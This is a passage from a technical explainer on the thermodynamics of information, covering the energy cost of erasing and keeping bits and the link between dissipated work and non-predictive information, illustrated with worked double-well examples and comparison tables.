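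The formula also shows how the work depends on reliability. This can be worked out exactly for a particle in a single parabolic valley whose left and right halves stand for 0 and 1. The work is 0.62 m₂/Dτ (in units of kT) for 90% success, 0.84 for 99% and 0.91 for 99.9%. Once the success rate is high, raising it further adds little to the work of a fast erasure. A reliable erasure does not ensure that the bit stays erased, however, because a particle in such a valley soon wanders back.

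All of this assumes strong drag. The cantilever takes about two periods of vibration to exchange energy with the air, so a shorter erasure leaves no time for heat to escape. Squeezing two wells into one then doubles the cantilever's temperature and raises its average energy from kT to 2kT. The work is therefore at least 1 kT instead of 0.693 kT, and the heat leaves later. At these speeds the simple protocol often left the cantilever in the wrong well, because it was still moving too vigorously when the barrier returned.

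Barros and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm to search for better protocols, each encoded as a neural network. They selected networks that combined few failures with little work in simulation, then ran them on the real device. The failure rate stayed between 0.1% and 1% at speeds where the simple protocol failed completely. An earlier study by the group had found that, for an erasure lasting one period (just under a millisecond), a learned protocol required about a quarter as much work as the simple one.

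One benchmark for the learned protocols is an imagined device that reads the bit and moves the cantilever only if it is in the wrong well. For an erasure lasting one period, this device would need about 2.1 kT, including the energy to clear its own record. The learned protocols needed slightly more. The slow-erasure formula predicts 4.9 kT at the same speed, so it is a poor guide to fast erasure when drag is weak. The benchmark isn't a strict minimum, because for strong drag the optimal protocol has a calculated speed-dependent energy 14% lower.

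Quantum mechanics may limit how fast a bit can be erased. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as a single quantum state that is either occupied or empty. Their result suggests that erasing it takes at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 K this is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Erasure in the bead experiments took more than 10¹⁴ times as long.

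### What keeping a record costs

A record that nobody touches needs no supply of energy. A bead in a deep well jiggles about, but on average it exchanges no heat with the water. The difficulty is that a collision will eventually carry it over the barrier. The average time before this happens is

$$t = t_0\,e^{\Delta U/kT}$$

where ΔU is the height of the barrier and t₀ is a time set by how quickly the particle moves. For the bead in the 2012 experiment t₀ was about 1 second, which gives the lifetime of roughly 3,000 seconds at 8 kT. Each additional kT multiplies the lifetime by 2.7. To last ten years, the same bead would need a barrier of about 20 kT.

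A faster device needs a higher barrier because it makes more attempts to cross it. If t₀ is a nanosecond, a ten-year lifetime requires a barrier of about 40 kT. For a memory of a billion such bits to lose only one in ten years, each bit needs about 61 kT. The barrier height grows only with the logarithm of the required lifetime or reliability, so storing data for much longer requires only a slightly higher barrier.

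A bit can have a high energy barrier without dissipating that much energy as heat. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* mentions a measurement in which a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT dissipated only 0.01 kT. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a related test in which experimenters moved charge slowly through a resistor without erasing information and dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

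If the barrier is too low, storing copies of the bit and correcting them can make up for it. Suppose three memories hold the same bit, each flips with a probability of 1% in some interval, and a device then resets any memory that disagrees with the other two. The bit is lost only if at least two memories flip in the same interval, which has a probability of about 0.03%. But each correction erases the uncertainty about which memory flipped, if any. This uncertainty is 0.166 nats, so the device must release at least 0.166 kT of heat per interval.

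With a barrier of 2.2 kT, the bead hops about every 10 seconds, so the probability of a flip reaches 1% after about 0.1 seconds. Three such beads, corrected every 0.1 seconds, would keep a bit for about 340 seconds on average and release at least 560 kT of heat in that time. A single bead behind a barrier of 8 kT would keep the bit about nine times longer and release no heat. Error correction is still useful when the barrier cannot go any higher or the memory has to be easy to change.

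Refreshing is a different remedy, suited to a memory whose state fades before it becomes ambiguous. Dynamic RAM, the main working memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a circuit has to read and restore every cell many times a second. If it restores a cell while the bit is still readable, no information has been lost, and Landauer's bound does not set the minimum energy required. The circuit only has to replace the free energy that leaked out.

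### Slow relaxation as a memory

Many systems store something about the past without having any separate record of it. A cell's receptors, for instance, take time to adjust to a new concentration outside, and until they have adjusted their state still depends on the old one. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Entropy Production Bounds the Accuracy of Computation in Markov Networks*, relate this kind of memory to dissipation. A Markov network is a set of states among which a system jumps at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. In their model an input signal sets the jump rates, and the network would settle into equilibrium if the signal stopped changing. Its output is the probability of being in some chosen group of states. While the signal changes, the output differs from its settled value by a lag ε. Close to equilibrium, the lag obeys

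$$\varepsilon^2 \le \tau_m\,\sigma$$

where σ is the rate at which the network produces entropy, in nats per second. The memory time τₘ measures how long the output's random fluctuations persist in equilibrium. It is the correlation between the output's fluctuations at two moments, added up over all the delays between them.

A symmetric double well is a two-state network. If the particle leaves each well about once every 10 seconds, fluctuations die away in 5 seconds, and τₘ is 1.25 seconds. Suppose a past signal has left the particle in the right-hand well with probability 0.6, while the present signal favours neither side. The lag is then 0.1, so the memory must dissipate at least 0.01/1.25 = 0.008 kT per second. With a barrier that allows one hop every 3,000 seconds, the minimum rate is 300 times smaller. As with static records, a higher barrier lets a system hold the same trace of the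 past with less dissipation.

Chen and Limmer conclude that accurate computation requires either substantial dissipation or long-lived memory. That conclusion is broader than the inequality supports. The inequality limits how large the lag can be, and lag is useful only when the correct output depends on past inputs. When the correct output depends on the present input alone, any lag is an error, and the inequality does not require a network with no lag to dissipate anything. In their simulations, a ten-state network trained on a task without memory had little lag, while a network trained on a task that depended on the past had a large lag, which cancelled the error that its settled output would have had.

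In simulations of four biological systems, including a bacterial gene switch and the way some algae protect themselves from strong light, each with 1,000 random inputs, the total squared lag never exceeded the bound. It came closest to the bound in systems with a single slow process. The result covers networks that settle into equilibrium when the input is constant. It would have to be extended to cover the many cellular networks that use energy continuously to stay away from equilibrium.

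### The gap between hardware and the bound

Computer hardware uses far more energy than any of these minimums. Bérut and colleagues put the energy per logic operation in the silicon circuits of 2012 at about 1,000 times Landauer's limit. Two years later, Jun and colleagues gave about 1,000 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, as the lowest energy for an elementary operation such as switching. Both figures are more than a decade old, so they are now useful only for their order of magnitude. They also cover only single operations. Writing a bit to a memory chip, refreshing it or moving it elsewhere also requires charging the wires that lead to it.

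Wires can easily account for most of a circuit's energy use. For example, a millimetre of wiring on a chip typically has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads. When a fixed supply charges it to 0.7 volts, the circuit's resistance turns half of the supplied energy into heat. That half is ½CV², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, so signalling one bit over one millimetre dissipates roughly 12 million kT.

Hardly any of this is fundamental. The unavoidable part is 0.693 kT if the operation erases a random bit, and nothing if it only moves a bit or overwrites one whose value the machine can work out from other data. Speed adds some heat in any device with drag or resistance, but the amount depends on the design. If a circuit raises the voltage on the wire gradually, over a time τ much longer than its response time RC, the heat falls to about CV² × RC/τ, which is inversely proportional to the duration,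 as it is for the bead. Reliability calls for barriers of perhaps 60 kT, but a machine that recovered the barrier energy after each operation would not have to supply it again. Conventional circuits dissipate the energy every time they switch, because recovering it would make them slower and more complicated.

Slowing down an ordinary memory chip would not bring it near the bound either. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real RAM cells in which heat rose in proportion to the operation's duration instead of falling. Leakage is a likely explanation, since transistors that hold a bit under power waste some current for as long as they are on. If an operation of duration τ loses B/τ to speed and Pτ to leakage, the total loss is smallest at τ = √(B/P), where it equals 2√(BP). Going slower than that wastes more energy, and the way to get closer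 to Landauer's bound is to reduce the leakage.

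## How retained information that does not predict becomes wasted work

In the experiments described so far, an operator reshaped an energy landscape according to a plan, but the forces on a molecule in a cell change at random with its surroundings. The molecule's state takes time to adjust, so at any moment it carries some information about what the surroundings have been doing. Still and colleagues calculated that each time the surroundings change, the molecule wastes kT of work for every nat of that information it loses.

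### A system that follows a random signal

The theory concerns a system with state s and a signal x that drives it. The system sits in a heat bath at temperature T, and its energy E(s, x) depends on both its own state and the signal. Time advances in steps, and each step has two halves:

1. In the work step, the signal changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system stays in state s_t. The change in energy is work.
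2. In the relaxation step, the signal stays at x_{t+1} while the bath moves the system from s_t to s_{t+1}. The change in energy is heat.

The signal may follow any random process. The system starts in equilibrium with the signal's first value, and its chance of jumping from one state to another depends only on its present state and the signal's present value. The one important restriction is that the system must not influence the signal.

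The whole derivation can use one small example, in which the signal is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.2 at each work step. The system is a particle in a double well, and the signal determines which well is lower. The particle's energy is zero when its state matches the signal and kT ln 9, about 2.2 kT, when it doesn't. Each relaxation step lasts long enough for the particle to reach equilibrium, where the odds of a match are 9 to 1, so the particle ends each relaxation step mismatched 10% of the time. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, studied a very similar model, a two-state system whose energy gap reverses whenever its environment switches, but they also let the environment switch before the system had finished relaxing.

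Two quantities describe what the particle's state has to do with the signal just before the signal moves:

$$I_{\text{mem}} = I[s_t;x_t] \qquad\qquad I_{\text{pred}} = I[s_t;x_{t+1}]$$

The instantaneous memory, I_mem, is the information the state holds about the signal's present value. The predictive information, I_pred, is the information the same state holds about the next value.

In the example, the particle is a copy of the signal with 10% errors, so I_mem is 0.531 bits. To find I_pred, consider how the particle could come to mismatch the next value. Either it mismatches now and the signal stays put, or it matches now and the signal flips:

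$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

A copy with 26% errors holds 1 − 0.827 = 0.173 bits. The non-predictive information, I_mem − I_pred, is 0.358 bits, or 0.248 nats. Still and colleagues also call this quantity nostalgia.

I_pred measures only how well someone who saw just the particle could guess the signal's next value. The particle itself doesn't calculate anything. In this case the guess would be right 74% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who saw the signal itself.

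### The waste in a work step

The derivation takes four lines. The average work done on the system as the signal moves is the change in its average energy at a fixed state:

$$W = \langle E(s_t,x_{t+1})\rangle - \langle E(s_t,x_t)\rangle$$

The next line needs the change in free energy. Anyone who wants to draw work from the system can take the signal's current value into account, because it sets the current landscape. The entropy that matters is therefore the uncertainty about s that remains once x is known, and the free energy is F = ⟨E(s, x)⟩ − kT H[s|x]. Over the work step it changes by

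$$\Delta F = \langle E(s_t,x_{t+1})\rangle - \langle E(s_t,x_t)\rangle - kT\,\big(H[s_t|x_{t+1}] - H[s_t|x_t]\big)$$

Dissipated work is W − ΔF. The energy terms cancel, which leaves

$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT\,\big(H[s_t|x_{t+1}] - H[s_t|x_t]\big)$$

The system has not moved, so its own entropy H[s_t] is the same before and after. Adding and subtracting it gives

$$\frac{W_{\text{diss}}}{kT} = \big(H[s_t]-H[s_t|x_t]\big) - \big(H[s_t]-H[s_t|x_{t+1}]\big) = I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$$

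with the information in nats. This is an equality, not a bound. The energy function has dropped out, so the result holds for any landscape and at any distance from equilibrium.

The example can be checked from the energies. Before the signal moves, the particle is in the high-energy state 10% of the time, so its average energy is 0.220 kT. Afterwards it is there 26% of the time, so its average energy is 0.571 kT. The work is the difference, 0.352 kT. The uncertainty about the particle, given the signal, rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. The free energy therefore rises by 0.352 − 0.248 = 0.104 kT, and the remaining 0.248 kT of work is wasted.

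### Why the old correlation becomes worthless

Work can be wasted in a step during which the system does nothing and no heat flows, because the opportunity to extract that work disappears. This happened when the bead sat unattended for a day.

An operator can extract work from the particle by levelling the two wells. The free energy formula gives a maximum of 0.588 kT if the operator starts just before the signal moves. Moving the signal adds 0.352 kT, so an operator who starts just afterwards might expect up to 0.939 kT. But one who sees only the signal's new value can get at most 0.691 kT, which falls short by the 0.248 kT.

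The shortfall arises because the operator does not know whether the signal has flipped. The particle matches the signal 90% of the time if it stayed the same, but only 10% of the time if it flipped. An operator who knew which had happened could use a procedure fitted to those odds. An operator who sees only the new value faces a mixture of the two cases, with odds of 74 to 26, and the best procedure for the mixture is not the best for either case. The particle still carries as much information about the old value as before, but that value no longer exists anywhere else, so no device can compare the particle with it. The same thing happened to the memory X when its partner Y flipped at random, so erasing X took more work.

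Keeping a separate record of the signal would not avoid this loss. An operator who recorded whether the signal had flipped could recover the full 0.939 kT. But a yes-or-no record with 20-to-80 odds has an entropy of 0.500 nats, so erasing it for the next step takes at least 0.500 kT of work, about twice what the record saved.

The loss therefore depends on what a device can know about the signal, and in some cases it is later recovered. For example, a slow system may have adjusted to a signal value, with 10% errors, when the signal moves briefly to an unrelated value and then returns. At the first move, the equality gives a dissipation of 0.368 kT, because the state holds no information about the new value. When the signal returns, the old correlation is useful again, so I_pred exceeds I_mem and the equality gives −0.368 kT. This cannot happen in the worked example, where the next value depends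 on the past only through the present one. The particle's state then holds information about the next value only through its information about the present one, so I_pred can never exceed I_mem.

Crooks and Still (2016) point out in *Marginal and Conditional Second Laws of Thermodynamics* that, for coupled systems in general, the quantity that correctly describes one system's entropy production depends on what the observer knows about the other.

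### Adding up the steps

The system relaxes after the work step. The signal is fixed during relaxation, so no work is done on the system, and by the second law, W ≥ ΔF, its free energy can only fall or stay the same. Nothing collects the free energy it loses, so relaxation can only add to the waste.

In the example, relaxation takes the particle from odds of 74 to 26 back to the equilibrium odds of 90 to 10. Its free energy above equilibrium is kT times the relative entropy between the two distributions:

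$$0.74\ln\frac{0.74}{0.9} + 0.26\ln\frac{0.26}{0.1} = 0.104$$

The 0.104 kT that the signal managed to store in the particle thus goes to waste as well.

Over a long run, every change in free energy occurs either in a work step or in a relaxation step. Summing over all of them gives the total dissipated work:

$$\frac{W_{\text{diss}}}{kT} = \sum_t\big(I_{\text{mem}}(t)-I_{\text{pred}}(t)\big) - \frac{\Delta F_{\text{relax}}}{kT} \;\ge\; \sum_t\big(I_{\text{mem}}(t)-I_{\text{pred}}(t)\big)$$

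Here ΔF_relax is the total change in free energy over all the relaxation steps, and it is zero or negative. The equality for each work step becomes a lower bound for the whole process, and how close the bound is to the true total varies greatly between systems. Still and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to the work in excess of the equilibrium requirement, since this excess is never smaller than the dissipated work.

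In the example, each full step wastes 0.248 + 0.104 = 0.352 kT, which is all the work the signal does. The particle's statistics are the same at the start of every step, so on average its energy and free energy don't change from one step to the next. As Quenneville and Sivak note, in any such steady state all the work is dissipated and leaves as heat. At 300 K, the heat is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step.

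In this example, an observer with a complete record of the signal would find the same total waste but divide it differently between the work and relaxation steps. For that observer, the work step wastes nothing. In the 20% of cases where the signal has flipped, the particle begins its relaxation with odds of 10 to 90 instead of 90 to 10, which wastes 1.758 kT. Averaged over all cases, the waste is again 0.352 kT.

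The table shows what happens when the same particle follows signals that flip more or less often.

| Flip probability | I_mem (bits) | I_pred (bits) | Waste in work step | Waste in relaxation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.531 | 0.173 | 0.248 kT | 0.104 kT | 0.352 kT |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.368 kT | 0.511 kT | 0.879 kT |

In every row the particle holds the same amount of information about the present value. If the signal never flips, the information stays accurate, and holding it takes no work, as for the bead in a deep well. If the signal is an independent coin toss each time, all of the information is out of date as soon as the signal moves, and the work step destroys the full 0.368 kT that the correlation was worth. The waste therefore depends on both how much information the memory holds and how long that information remains true.

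Real signals and molecules change at the same time rather than in alternating steps, so *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) adapted the derivation to continuous time. When the steps are very short, the signal rarely changes within one, and I_pred nearly equals I_mem. The rate at which the difference between them accumulates, multiplied by kT, is a lower bound on the power the sensor consumes. For the two-state particle, suppose that the signal flips about once every 10 seconds and the particle relaxes much faster. The difference then accumulates at 0.176 nats per second, so driving the particle takes at least 0.176 kT per second.

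### An extra term in Landauer's bound

The heat released follows from the same accounting. Conservation of energy gives −Q = W − ΔE, and W is the gain in free energy plus the dissipated work. Together these give

$$-Q = kT\,\big(H[s_0|x_0]-H[s_\tau|x_\tau]\big) + W_{\text{diss}}$$

where 0 and τ mark the beginning and end of the process. The first term is Landauer's. It is kT times the information erased, here meaning the fall in uncertainty about the system's state once the signal is known. Inserting the lower bound on the dissipated work gives the version of Still and colleagues:

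$$-Q \ge kT\,\Big(H[s_0|x_0]-H[s_\tau|x_\tau] + \sum_t\big(I_{\text{mem}}(t)-I_{\text{pred}}(t)\big)\Big)$$

For the particle in the example, the entropy given the signal is 0.325 nats at both the start and the end, so Landauer's bound applied to the whole process requires no heat. With the extra term, a thousand steps must release at least 248 kT, and they actually release 352 kT.

Heat flows only during relaxation steps, so Landauer's original bound can be applied to each of those steps separately. When the signal moves, the uncertainty about the particle, given the signal, rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. Relaxation brings it back down to 0.325 nats, which erases 0.248 nats and must release at least 0.248 kT of heat. Adding up these minimum amounts over all the relaxation steps gives exactly the refined bound. The non-predictive term is therefore the ordinary Landauer heat of erasure, released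 repeatedly because the signal keeps moving and raising the uncertainty again. Comparing only the beginning and end of the process misses these repeated erasures because it shows only the net change in uncertainty.

The same quantity also measures learning. In a steady state, I_mem is the same at every step, so relaxation has to restore the correlation lost when the signal moves. The particle's information about the current value falls from 0.531 to 0.173 bits when the signal moves, and returns to 0.531 bits as the particle relaxes. *What we learn from the learning rate* (2017) finds that in a steady state, the rate of this gain equals the rate at which changes in the signal make the stored information obsolete. A system that gains a lot of new information per step may therefore just be losing its old information quickly. The rate measures how much new information the system needs to maintain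 its correlation with the signal, not how strong that correlation is.

*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) finds that devices that generate a random pattern need extra work if they store information about the pattern's past and later discard it without it ever appearing in the pattern's future. The extra work is proportional to the amount of such information. The paper describes this as conceptually similar to nostalgia.

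### Why an efficient memory has to predict

Still and colleagues conclude that any system with nonzero memory must be predictive to operate at maximum energy efficiency. The nonzero-memory condition matters because I_mem − I_pred is also zero when both terms are zero. Changing the energy gap in the example while holding the flip probability at 0.2 illustrates this.

| Energy gap | Mismatch at equilibrium | I_mem (bits) | I_pred (bits) | Total waste per step |
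|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kT ln 3 | 25% | 0.189 | 0.066 | 0.110 kT |
| kT ln 9 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.173 | 0.352 kT |
| kT ln 99 | 1% | 0.919 | 0.266 | 0.901 kT |

The particle with no energy gap does not respond to the signal and wastes no work. If low dissipation were the only aim, it would be best to have no memory. Still and colleagues exclude this case because many biological systems can function only if their states correspond to something in the environment, which requires some memory. This premise is reasonable, but it is about what the system is for and does not come from the thermodynamics.

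The lower rows show diminishing returns. Widening the gap from kT ln 9 to kT ln 99 adds 0.388 bits to I_mem but only 0.093 bits to I_pred, so the waste more than doubles. Even a perfect record of this signal's present value would hold only 0.278 bits about the next value. Quenneville and Sivak found the same trend in their model, where the non-predictive information grew with the energy gap and with the speed at which the system relaxed, and vanished as either went to zero.

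For this signal, no system with a memory can avoid the waste. A general inequality for binary signals that flip with probability f limits I_pred to (1 − 2f)² times I_mem. At f = 0.2 that is 36%, so at least 64% of what any system holds about the present value is non-predictive. The conclusion that an efficient memory must predict is therefore best read as a comparison among systems with the same amount of memory, where those with more predictive information waste less in their work steps. Still and colleagues likewise describe their result as calling for inference that maximises predictive power at a given level of memory.

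The comparison matters most when a signal has several features, some lasting and some fleeting. Suppose the surroundings have one feature that almost never changes and another that is set by a coin toss at every step. A particle coupled to either feature could hold 0.531 bits about that feature's present state. Based on the figures for flip probabilities of 0 and 0.5, a particle coupled to the lasting feature would waste almost nothing, while one coupled to the fleeting feature would waste 0.879 kT per step. This difference arises even though neither particle uses its information to make predictions.

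Still and colleagues suggest that this applies at every scale of biology, down to single molecules. They argue that natural selection favours energetic efficiency, and they cite molecular motors such as F₁-ATPase and myosin V, which, when stalled, exert nearly the maximum torque or force their fuel allows. This is evidence that some molecular machines are highly efficient, but showing that they became so by reducing non-predictive information would require measuring I_mem and I_pred.

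The conclusion also requires that the system not influence the signal. *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (2022), a review of machines with two interacting parts, explains that if a signal's changes depend only on its present value, they can only destroy its correlation with the system. If the signal responds to the system, its changes can also create correlation, so I_mem − I_pred can be negative. In Szilard's engine, for example, the particle can be treated as the system and the lever as the signal. The two are uncorrelated until the lever moves to record which side the particle is on. In that step I_mem is zero and I_pred is ln 2 nats, so the formula gives a dissipation of −kT ln 2, equal in size to the work the engine then extracts. An agent that acts on its surroundings constantly influences its signal, so predicting better may not make it more efficient. *Information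 Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) proves that in some environments an agent that extracts work as efficiently as possible has to forget some of its own past actions, and so cannot predict as well as it otherwise might.

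## How much of the total waste the bound accounts for

Non-predictive information gives the waste in the work steps exactly, but it is only a lower bound on the total because it leaves out the free energy lost in relaxation. In the worked example, where the signal flips with probability 0.2 per step, it accounts for 0.248 kT of the 0.352 kT total, or 70%. That share falls to 42% if the signal flips half the time and rises to 98% if it flips in only 1% of steps. When flips are rare, each step shifts the particle's odds only slightly. The non-predictive information is proportional to that shift, while the free energy lost in relaxation is proportional to its square and becomes negligible.

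### Two-state systems in continuous time

Quenneville and Sivak studied this share, which they call φ:

$$\phi = \frac{I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}}}{W_{\text{diss}}/kT}$$

They made the steps so short that the signal and the particle in effect change continuously. The signal flips at a rate κ_env. The particle hops from the higher well to the lower at a rate k₊ and back at a slower rate k₋, and the energy gap between the wells is kT ln(k₊/k₋). They took the slower rate as the particle's response rate, k_sys. For a gap much smaller than kT, they calculated the steady state explicitly and found

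$$\phi = \frac{1}{1+\kappa_{\text{env}}/k_{\text{sys}}}$$

In their numerical results, φ rose with the gap, so they concluded that φ always lies between this weak-driving value, its lower limit, and 1. They then computed φ for many particles whose two energy gaps differ in size, and for signals that leave one state nine times as fast as the other. φ never fell below the lower limit. For these more general models, the limit is supported by a numerical scan but not proved.

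For the symmetric model, a short calculation does prove it. Let m be the probability that the particle mismatches the signal. Flips raise m at the rate κ_env(1 − 2m), and in a steady state hops must lower it at the same rate, which fixes the odds of a match at (κ_env + k₊)/(κ_env + k₋). An average flip does work of (1 − 2m) times the energy gap, and it destroys (1 − 2m) ln((1 − m)/m) nats of information. Dividing one by the other gives

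$$\phi = \frac{\ln\dfrac{\kappa_{\text{env}}+k_+}{\kappa_{\text{env}}+k_-}}{\ln\dfrac{k_+}{k_-}}$$

The numerator and denominator are the logarithms of the particle's actual and equilibrium odds of a match, respectively. The bound is therefore tight when the particle has time to approach equilibrium between flips. The expression equals the average of k/(κ_env + k) as ln k runs from ln k₋ to ln k₊. That fraction grows with k, so its average is at least its value at k₋, which is the weak-driving limit.

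The table gives the limit for three rate ratios, together with exact figures for the usual energy gap of kT ln 9. The last two columns are averages over the time between consecutive flips.

| k_sys/κ_env | Lower limit on φ | φ at a gap of kT ln 9 | I_mem (bits) | Non-predictive information (nats) | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 0.507 | 1.66 | 1.72 kT |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 0.350 | 1.07 | 1.46 kT |
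| 0.1 | 9% | 25% | 0.052 | 0.15 | 0.59 kT |

(The particle in the top row loses more between flips than it holds at any moment, because it keeps regaining what the signal's changes destroy.)

A low φ does not mean that a system is wasteful. The sluggish particle in the bottom row wastes about a third as much as the fast one, but the bound accounts for only a quarter of the sluggish particle's waste. Multiplying the measured difference between its I_mem and I_pred by kT would therefore underestimate its dissipation by a factor of four.

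### Why a good sensor carries so much non-predictive information

The particle that tracks the signal best in this table also has the most non-predictive information, which looks odd if efficient systems are supposed to avoid it. In a steady state, relaxation restores exactly the information that the signal's move destroyed:

$$I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}} = I[s_{t+1};x_{t+1}] - I[s_t;x_{t+1}]$$

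The right-hand side is what the system learns about the new signal value as it relaxes. Barato, Hartich and Seifert introduced this learning rate in 2014, and others used it to measure how well a sensor performs. *Sensory capacity* (2015) defines it as the rate at which the sensor's own changes reduce uncertainty about the present signal. Horowitz and Esposito called the same quantity information flow. According to Ehrich and Sivak's 2022 review, *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems*, it is the term that lets each of two interacting systems have its own second law.

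Quenneville and Sivak point out that φ had already appeared in the sensor literature as an "informational efficiency", the information learned per unit of entropy produced, which makes a high φ good. In the 2012 interpretation, φ is the share of the waste that comes from holding information that fails to predict.

The two readings are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Still and colleagues compare systems with equal memory and ask which wastes less. The sensor papers mostly keep the signal fixed and vary how strongly or quickly the sensor responds. A sensor that responds more usually has more memory, and so can lose more information when the signal changes. The symmetric two-state model can't separate these effects because the mismatch probability m fixes both I_mem and the rate of loss. Any two such particles with the same memory of the same signal therefore have the same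 non-predictive information.

When the signal is more complicated, a receptor's mutual information with it and its learning rate can move in opposite directions. Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge, in *What we learn from the learning rate*, modelled a receptor exposed to a concentration that rises and falls through a series of levels. They increased the number of levels while keeping the average period the same, which made the signal more regular. The mutual information rose to a plateau, while the learning rate fell towards zero. A receptor can therefore carry a lot of information about a signal, almost all of it predictive, provided that the signal is nearly deterministic.

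In another of their models, Brittain and colleagues varied the receptor's speed but not the signal. Faster receptors always held more information about the concentration, both at present and at the later times the team checked. But the learning rate peaked at an intermediate speed, and they could find no sense in which the receptor at that peak tracked the signal best. They also imagine two sensors with equal information about the present, one of which follows features of the signal that quickly become irrelevant. That sensor has the higher learning rate because it has to refresh its information more often, but it is if anything the worse of the two. This fits the 2012 reading well. In simple models, the learning rate rises with the quality of the memory only because a better memory of an unpredictable signal needs more upkeep.

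The sensor doesn't necessarily supply the energy for this. The receptors in these models use no fuel, and whatever changes the concentration does the work.

### Bounds that capture more of the waste

In a preprint of their paper, Quenneville and Sivak suggested that the lower limit on φ should also hold for systems with more than two states. They did not test this, and the limit does not hold for one of the simplest continuous systems, a bead in a laser trap whose centre moves at random.

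Suppose that a spring-like force pulls the trap's centre towards a fixed point while random kicks push it away, so that it forgets its position at a rate κ_env. The bead relaxes towards the centre at a rate k_sys. Let A be the variance of the centre's position divided by the variance of the bead's thermal jiggling in a still trap, and let c = k_sys/(k_sys + κ_env). The bead's motion is then Gaussian, and the steady state gives

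$$\frac{\text{waste per second}}{kT} = \kappa_{\text{env}}\,c\,A \qquad\qquad \phi = \frac{c}{1+c(1-c)A}$$

For a trap that barely moves, A is small and φ equals c, as in the weak-driving formula. Stronger driving lowers φ here instead of raising it. With k_sys ten times κ_env, φ is 84% at A = 1 and only 10% at A = 100, when the trap wanders ten times as far as the bead fluctuates. The limit from the two-state models would be 91%. φ falls because dragging a bead twice as far in the same time takes four times the work, while the learning rate cannot exceed k_sys nats per second, however far the trap moves. This does not happen with a two-state particle, because the work of a flip depends only on its energy gap.

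Two papers from 2025 recover the missing part for systems of this kind, in which strong drag damps all motion and the position changes continuously. Matsumoto, Sasa and Dechant (2025), in *Learning rate matrix and information-thermodynamic trade-off relation*, showed that the heat has to exceed kT times the learning rate by an amount that grows with the square of that rate. Cho and Jeong (2025), in *Exact Identity Linking Entropy Production and Mutual Information*, use a form of the result that reduces, for a single confined bead, to

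$$\frac{\text{heat per second}}{kT} \ge \ell + \frac{\ell^2}{D\,\mathcal{F}}$$

Here ℓ is the learning rate in nats per second and D is the bead's diffusion coefficient. 𝓕 is a Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likely positions of the trap change with the position of the bead. (It is the average square of the slope of ln p(signal | bead) with respect to the bead's position.)

For the bead in the wandering trap, the new bound equals the actual waste. With k_sys = 10κ_env and A = 100, the learning rate is 8.9κ_env and the squared term is 82.0κ_env, which add up to the actual waste of 90.9κ_env. The original bound accounts for only about a tenth of this. Calculating the new bound requires knowing D and 𝓕 as well as the two mutual informations.

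Cho and Jeong also sharpened the bound for systems with several variables. They divide the dissipation beyond kTℓ into a part that can be seen in the system's motion alone and a part that can be seen only by also tracking the signal. Only the second part contributes to learning. In one of their models, a variable z drives y, which drives x, and the system consists of x and y. At equal coupling strengths, the part that depends on z made up 33% of the dissipation beyond kTℓ, and the squared term accounted for more than 99.9% of that part. The remaining 67% came from y driving x and was unrelated to learning about z.

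Neither result covers the two-state particle. Matsumoto and colleagues say that extending theirs to systems that jump between discrete states is not straightforward.

### Signals with a longer memory

I_pred measures only information about the signal's next step. One objection is that this counts information about tomorrow's signal as waste if it doesn't help predict the next second, even though it may be worth keeping.

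The objection does not apply to the many signals whose earlier values do not help to predict later ones once the present value is known. A system that cannot influence such a signal can be correlated with its future only through its present value, so the system has no more information about the whole future than about the next value.

As in the worked example, the same condition guarantees that non-predictive information is never negative. Ehrich and Sivak write the rate of loss as a sum over the signal's possible jumps. Each jump contributes its rate times the relative entropy between the system's distribution given the signal's old value and its distribution given the new one, and neither factor can be negative.

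Signals with a longer memory are different. For example, a signal might show A on even steps and B on odd steps, where two coin tosses long ago fixed the values of A and B. Its last two values predict its future perfectly, but its present value alone gives no information about the next.

A fast particle that follows every value with 10% errors has an I_mem of 0.368 nats and an I_pred of zero. It wastes 0.879 kT per step, the same as if a fresh coin toss set each value. A second particle responds only to A. The signal tilts its landscape on even steps, and on odd steps the landscape is level, with a barrier high enough to hold the particle in place. As with the earlier signal that moved away briefly and came back, the formula gives a waste of 0.368 kT when A changes to B and −0.368 kT when A returns. The total waste over the full cycle is zero, which is correct because the work the particle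 gives up when the landscape levels out equals the work it takes in when the tilt returns.

So the one-step measure counts information stored for later use as waste, but subtracts it again if the system still holds the information when it becomes useful. If the system has relaxed in the meantime, the waste is real. A positive value at one moment therefore doesn't show that the system should have stored less. For signals like this one, only the sum over a stretch at least as long as the signal's memory is informative.

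We can avoid the problem by letting x stand for everything about the surroundings that bears on their future, which here means both features and which of them is on display. Marzen and Crutchfield developed their continuous-time formulas with such signals in mind. The particle that responds to A then has no non-predictive information at any step. Neither does the fast particle, because its information about A remains accurate while B is on display. All of the fast particle's 0.879 kT moves into the relaxation steps, and φ drops from 42% to zero. A fuller description of the signal therefore guarantees the sign of the measure, but the bound may then account for none of the waste in a plainly wasteful system.

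### Feedback and quantum correlations

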